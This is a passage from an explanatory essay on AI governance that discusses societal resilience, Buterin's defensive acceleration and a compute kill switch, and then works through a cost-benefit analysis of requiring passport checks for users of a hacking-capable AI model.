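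Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that institutions need serious reform. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central, with alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake. In medicine, they think AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they would look for ways to speed up testing. Reforms like that would change how regulators and hospitals work, but most wouldn't require patients to identify themselves to anyone new.

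Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as good at open-ended work as its scores on easily checked tasks suggest. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, society may have longer to adapt than METR's figures imply. They don't rely on this, though, and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

Nobody yet knows how well resilience will work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Money is at least becoming available. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually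 mean?*

Buterin's programme for defensive technology deals more with who holds power. Buterin (2025), in *Vitalik's new article*, sums it up as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration", or d/acc. Besides secure software, he favours cleaner indoor air, which would slow the spread of an engineered virus. Governments would probably need building codes and inspectors to clean the air in every school and office. Landlords would have to pay for the improvements, but nobody would have to record who was in the building.

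If making companies and users liable for harm proved too weak, even Buterin would want a kill switch that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed a new permission each week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies couldn't use them to punish one hospital or one country. That removes much of the unchecked power that worries Pettit, but it also means a dispute between the bodies could shut down every hospital that relied on such chips, unless the design exempted hospitals.

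Both strategies would reshape institutions, though they would generally place more demands on organisations than on individuals. They work best against harms that societies can survive and learn from, like fraud and most cyberattacks. They offer much less protection against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover, and the case for restrictions is strongest there.

### Five questions to ask of a measure

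The cost-benefit test and the two ideas of freedom suggest five questions:

1. **Is it necessary?** A measure can be better than doing nothing and still be a waste if a cheaper one would remove most of the risk.
2. **Does it work on people who try to evade it?** Stopping people who were never dangerous does nothing to lower the probability of disaster.
3. **Is it narrow?** Collecting less information from fewer people lowers the cost and leaves less to abuse.
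4. **Can people undo it?** A 1% yearly chance of abuse becomes a 26% chance over 30 years.
5. **Can someone it harms appeal?** Without an appeal to somebody independent, whoever runs the measure has unchecked power.

Judging whether a rule is necessary requires comparing it with other measures. Suppose a strict rule lowers the yearly risk of a $100 trillion loss by 0.4 percentage points and costs $300 billion a year, including expected abuse. The reduction is worth $400 billion a year, so the rule is worth its cost when considered alone. But if a mild rule costing $20 billion a year would lower the risk by 0.3 points, replacing it with the strict rule would cost another $280 billion for a further reduction of only 0.1 points, worth $100 billion.

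### A passport check, from start to finish

Suppose a legislature wants everyone who uses an AI model with strong hacking skills to show a passport, and wants the company to keep a copy. The model has 50 million users. Without the check, there is a 2% chance each year that someone uses a model like it for an attack that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

Most of the 50 million users never ask the model to break into anything. The company could block requests for working attacks by default and check the passports of only the people who want the block removed, perhaps 200,000 security professionals and volunteers. As long as the block is hard to get around, the other 49.8 million users don't need a passport check.

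Attackers will try to avoid the check. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 download a model that no company controls, and half of the remaining 700 buy or borrow a verified account. The check stops the other 350. They are probably the least skilled, so suppose they account for only 17.5% of the expected damage, half their share of attackers. Stopping them is worth $175 million a year.

If a professional body vouched for each person under a different pseudonym at each company, the company wouldn't need to keep passports. The law should also forbid using the company's records for immigration or tax enforcement, because governments readily find new uses for databases, as they have with bank records.

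Not collecting passport copies makes the measure much easier to undo, because repealing the law can't recover copies that hackers have already stolen. The law could also expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it, and the company would delete its records if the law expired.

Some honest people will still fail the check. A volunteer with no employer or professional body to vouch for them should be able to offer a record of flaws they have reported. Appeals should go to a reviewer independent of both the company and the government, because some applicants will be investigating that government's spyware.

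The original proposal fails the test. At $5 per user, checking 50 million people costs $250 million a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of a leak that does $20 billion of harm, the expected harm adds another $200 million a year. The total of $450 million exceeds the $175 million benefit. It would still exceed the benefit if the attackers the check stopped were as dangerous as the rest, because the benefit would then be $350 million.

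The narrow version does much better. Checking 200,000 people at $50 each costs $10 million, and delays to honest security work might cost another $40 million. Suppose a leak would do $1 billion of harm, since it would harm fewer people but could expose who was investigating whom. A 1% chance of a leak then adds $10 million in expected harm, for a total of $60 million.

At that price, the check is worthwhile if it removes more than 6% of the expected loss. The reduction could fall below 6% if the models anyone can download became nearly as good at hacking as the restricted one. More attackers would then avoid the check, while the 200,000 honest users would still have to complete it. The legislature should find out whether that has happened before it renews the law.
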